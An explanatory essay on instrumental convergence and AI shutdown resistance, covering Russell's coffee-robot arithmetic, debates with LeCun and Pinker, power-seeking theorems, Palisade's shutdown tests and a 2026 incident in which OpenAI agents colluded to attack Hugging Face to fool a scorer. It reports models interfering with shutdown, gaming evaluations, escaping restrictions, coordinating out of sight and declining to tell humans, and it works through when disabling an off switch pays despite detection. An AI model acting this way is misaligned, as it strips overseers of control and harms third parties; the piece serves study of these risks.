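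A machine could have a reason to keep its current goals, since changing them could make it less likely to achieve them. Suppose engineers plan to change a chess program so that it ranks draws above wins. The changed program will win fewer games, so the change is bad by the program's current standard. A program that could foresee this and prevent the change would have a reason to do so.

Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar intermediate goals for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom paired it with the thesis, which Pinker largely accepts, that goals are separate from intelligence. If both are true, even a dull goal may lead an intelligent machine to do dangerous things.

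According to a 2014 IEET summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a goal is convergent if it is likely to improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, whatever that is, in many different environments. Bostrom's list of convergent goals begins with self-preservation and keeping the same goals, and also includes better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom's claim is more modest than Omohundro's and easier to defend, because it covers a wide range of goals rather than systems of any design. It allows for exceptions, since a machine whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to protect itself, and one that has to add two numbers in the next second has no use for a power station.

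### The coffee robot

Russell's standard example is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. As he told *Vanity Fair* in 2017, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 0.2 chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, but the effort lowers its score by 0.05, leaving 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A robot that picks the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch.

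Being off counts as 0 in this calculation only because the coffee does not arrive. None of the numbers represents a fear of death or a dislike of people.

But the result depends on how much the robot loses by disabling the switch. Here, it gains only if the chance that someone will use the switch is greater than 0.05. Punishment could also deter the robot. If people would catch it tampering 30% of the time and shut it down for good, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. But if people caught it only 10% of the time, disabling the switch would be worth 0.85. Deterrence therefore becomes less reliable as machines become more capable and harder to catch.

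### A machine that is unsure what people want

The robot in this example is certain that its task is worth doing, so it does not treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that getting the coffee might be a bad idea.

Now suppose the machine is trying to do what people really want, but is unsure what that is. It estimates a 0.8 chance that its task is worth +1 and a 0.2 chance that the task would do harm, worth −2. People know which is true and press the switch only if the task is harmful. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) − 0.05 = 0.35. It has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the switch prevents a result that the machine itself scores as bad.

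Russell based his proposal for safer AI on this idea. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, analyses a similar problem, and Russell explained the approach to general readers in *Human Compatible*. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learns what people want from their behaviour, including any attempt to switch it off.

The example assumes that people recognise harm, have time to press the switch, and never press it by mistake. The next table relaxes the last assumption. Each error rate is the chance that people make the wrong decision, either stopping a good task or allowing a harmful one.

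| What the machine believes about its task | People's error rate | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of harm | 0% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 20% chance of harm | 10% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 20% chance of harm | 40% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1% chance of harm | 10% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

With a 20% chance of harm, people can make many mistakes before the machine has a reason to override them. The last row is more worrying, because a machine that is 99% sure its task is good will disable the switch even though people are right nine times out of ten. So Russell's proposal works only if the machine stays uncertain enough, and a machine that is wrongly confident is as hard to stop as the coffee robot.

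The example also treats "people" as one person. People disagree about what is harmful, and a thief might switch off a security robot for reasons of his own. Another difficulty, which Russell raised in a 2020 conversation with Pinker, is that a machine that aims to satisfy people could change what they want so that they are easier to satisfy. Almost anything it does will influence them somewhat, and Russell said nobody knew which influences were reasonable.

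### The Facebook debate of 2019

In September 2019, LeCun posted on Facebook the *Scientific American* article he wrote with Zador, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion.

An early commenter pointed out that the article did not address instrumental goals. He wrote that a machine that has to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money. Russell then gave a simple mathematical model of the coffee robot. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person, the robot's best plan includes pressing that button. The robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct. Russell's conclusion follows only because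 pressing the button has no downside in his model.

Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to survive, and people can turn it off.
- A designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Designers can include a way to add safeguards later, much as education and laws correct people's behaviour.
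- Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first will always win if it has similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first answer is a good reason to give machines tasks that end. But people most need the switch while the machine is still working, and a task such as running a company has no natural end. The third answer depends on the machine accepting the change, and a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to resist new safeguards as the chess program has to resist the update. LeCun's claim about specialised machines looks weaker now that general language models do better than most programs built for a single language task.

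Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan. It would risk retaliation unless it was all-powerful, in which case it could protect its switch with a force field instead. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which works but is hardly the natural solution. Russell answered that a machine nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador was right that the coffee robot has little reason to kill anyone, but people still couldn't stop it if it had a force field.

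Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a machine that did not share human values. Russell replied that companies did so all the time, for instance when social media programs maximised clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, pointed out that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, so capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought this unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

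Both had a point. Facebook's engineers made the mistake Russell described, and they could correct it because their program did nothing to stop them. The example therefore doesn't show what would happen with a program that acted to prevent correction.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans live mostly alone and would gain little from ruling others, so the instrumental argument also implies that they would not try. His claim that almost no AI system of 2019 was autonomous was better supported. Those systems learned a task in advance and then carried it out, and nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, as the agents of 2026 do.

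Bengio tried to mediate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk. He added that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun thought the real disagreement was about how likely people were to build a very powerful machine with a bad objective that they could not change. He considered the risk small because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do to a person.

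### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker and Russell discussed the same question on a podcast in June 2020, and the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) gives the transcript. Pinker rejected the idea that an intelligent system must protect itself. He said that his phone did nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony.

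The phone is a weak example because it does not make plans. The bee is a better example, but it doesn't contradict Russell. Its death serves the colony, and under the instrumental argument, a machine will protect itself only when its survival serves its goal. If its destruction would serve the goal better, the machine has a reason to accept being destroyed.

Pinker then turned to stories in which a machine told to cure cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. He called these stories self-refuting, because a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent, and nobody would give it control of the world's infrastructure without testing it. He said that car designers aim for speed but also install brakes and a catalytic converter.

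Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". That definition removes the danger but provides no method for building such a machine. He also thought the number of goals was irrelevant, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures. A list of a thousand human concerns might leave out a million others. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. The machine might push whatever the list left out to an extreme, as in his earlier argument about optimisation.

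Pinker answered that engineers should test every system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic error. To test a very powerful machine properly, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and everything the machine might do in it.

Pinker argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to control. In his view, the machine could not foresee how people would react, and it would have to learn about the physical world through slow experiments. This is a strong objection to the idea of an all-powerful machine, but a much weaker one to the idea of a machine that is better than people at achieving its goals.

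Russell offered the fossil fuel industry as a real example. Borrowing Hillis's comparison between companies and machines, he said that the industry had pursued profit, ignored the damage to the climate and outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker explained it more simply, saying that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody had to pay for the damage. Pinker's explanation is probably better as history, but it also supports Russell's point, because companies leave damage that nobody has to pay for out of their objective.

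Pinker objected to arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous loss, since they could justify spending money on almost any fantasy. He asked whether people should also worry about toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was wise.

Their forecasts differed less than this suggests. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected people to get early warnings and respond to them. Pinker wanted engineers to anticipate and prevent failures. They disagreed mainly about whether discussing extinction helped with that work or, as Pinker feared, took talented people away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

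### What "most goals" means

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly in words, but in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to prove part of the argument mathematically. They defined a machine's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. A full bank account gives someone power in this sense because it helps with almost anything they might want.

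For example, suppose a machine can either accept shutdown or stay on and then choose between three other final states. Its goal gives the four states scores of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, and only the final state's score counts. Shutdown scores 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is better in the other 18. If staying on let the machine choose between 99 other final states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

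Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a large class of mathematical models. In these models, a choice that leaves open at least as many suitable options as another is as good or better under at least half of the rearranged versions of any goal.

"Most goals" therefore means most of the ways to assign scores to outcomes, not most of the goals that engineers would choose. Engineers might deliberately pick one of the six orders in which the machine prefers shutdown.

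The theorems are also about machines that always find the best plan, which training seldom produces. Turner and colleagues warned that their results did not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. Turner went further in a 2022 essay, arguing that training does not necessarily make a system pursue its reward. Rewards strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, so the system may acquire a collection of habits instead of a single goal.

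The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would favour choices that left less to chance, preserved its present desires and gave it more choices later. The tendency to preserve desires supports part of Bostrom's list, and the tendency to seek more choices gives a machine some reason to stay on, since a machine that is off makes no choices. But Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies supported Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

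In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), another philosopher, David Thorstad, argued that the theorems leave a wide gap between having some use for power and taking enough of it to disempower humanity. A robot vacuum cleaner gains power in Turner's sense when it charges its battery, because it keeps more options open, but this does not make it dangerous.

Thorstad's objection shows that a theorem about options does not close the gap, but it leaves open whether another argument could. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith tried to close it with an argument in six premises. He wrote that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have "instrumental incentives to seek power over humans". But the incentive was only part of his case. People would also have to build such agents, fail to make them safe and deploy them anyway, and the agents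 would have to gain enough power to disempower everyone. Carlsmith first put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

### Tests of shutdown

Watching trained systems is the best way to find out whether they behave like the coffee robot. In 2025, researchers at Palisade gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

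Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clearer instructions. They told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, and the interference stopped.

This result fits an instrumental goal much better than a fear of death, which would not disappear when someone clarified the instructions. The models interfered when they could read their instructions as putting the task first. Some people find it reassuring that a clear sentence solved the problem, but users often give unclear instructions, and this was a small test with easy puzzles.

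### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

The evidence from July 2026 is more worrying because the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, and were not playing a part in a story about shutdown. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack.

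METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had discovered within hours how to produce the right answers without doing their tasks. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they got the answers, and they wanted to find out how to fool it. METR had an AI program label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack, allowing several reasons per agent.

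| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

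About 60 of the agents seemed to focus mainly on the scorer, and about 30 on solutions or other agents' records. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and METR found no sign that they valued the attack for its own sake. Their goal was a high score, and they attacked Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to fool the scorer. This is what Omohundro meant when he said that a system with a harmless goal might still do harm.

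The attack was also pointless, because the check the agents expected did not exist and they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A system can do damage for instrumental reasons even when it is wrong about what it needs.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents had done many things for "instrumental convergence-type reasons". For instance, they worked hard to improve their internet access without a specific plan for using it. In earlier cases of cheating, models had usually looked for a quick way to pass a particular test. These agents pursued projects over several days and seemed willing to start some that might take weeks.

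The agents did not always protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help others to cheat. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one of them wrote before agreeing. "Sacrifice rational." Its reasoning was that the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it had little to gain by continuing. Like Pinker's bee, it sacrificed itself for the group. An agent with a survival instinct would be expected to refuse, but the instrumental argument allows for such a sacrifice.

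The agents were not generally hostile to people either. METR found that they tried to mislead the scorer far more than they tried to deceive humans. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But most carried on even when they recognised the attack was outside their task. Only a handful considered telling a human, and none did.

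The labels are rough because METR did not have time to check them in detail, and because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what caused its behaviour. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They did not think it had hidden anything, but Cotra admitted that they would have struggled to tell if it had.

### Less alarming explanations

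Some observers thought people were reading too much into the incident. In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026), a blogger complained that journalists exaggerated the models' agency and nearly left out the people who trained and tested them. AI companies deliberately build models that keep trying and work together, and these abilities also make the models good hackers.

This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it does not remove the danger. The company wanted a persistent system, and the system persisted in an attack the company did not want. If commercial pressure leads companies to build persistent machines, they are choosing the kind to which the coffee argument applies best.

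Training may also have taught the agents some of the behaviour directly. Cotra told Patel that, according to OpenAI, training had rewarded cooperation between agents and, in some runs, attempts to break out of restricted computers. To that extent, much as Turner's essay would suggest, the agents may have been repeating habits instead of working out what their goal required. But training could not have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. Cotra compared them to people, who evolved instincts but can also make a long-term plan to become a senator.

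The agents' talk of sacrifice and the "collective" probably came from human writing and is not evidence that they felt loyalty. Patel suggested that training might have given groups of agents a shared reward, in which case helping another agent would be part of the goal.

The number of agents also adds less evidence than it seems to. If 97 people independently gave the same reason for a crime, that would be strong evidence of a common motive. But these agents were mostly copies of the same model with similar instructions, so Patel thought they behaved almost like one individual. This makes the incident weaker evidence about AI models in general. It is also bad news for safety, because if one copy cheats, the others may well do the same, and people cannot count on one of them to report it.

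Agents can also do harm through poor judgement, without seeking power or trying to cheat. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven case studies in which agents misjudged what people wanted, who had authority over them and how drastic a response should be. One agent was trying to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program and did not check that the information was gone. Better judgement would fix mistakes like this, but it might make an agent with the wrong goal more effective.

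Patel wondered whether the subject of the test had made the agents more inclined to commit crimes, since they were thinking about hacking from the start. Cotra thought the impossible tasks mattered more. OpenAI had described another agent that broke out of its restricted computer and cheated on a biology task after someone failed to give it a working version of a tool it needed. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the July test with different impossible tasks, but OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and said that nobody could use it.
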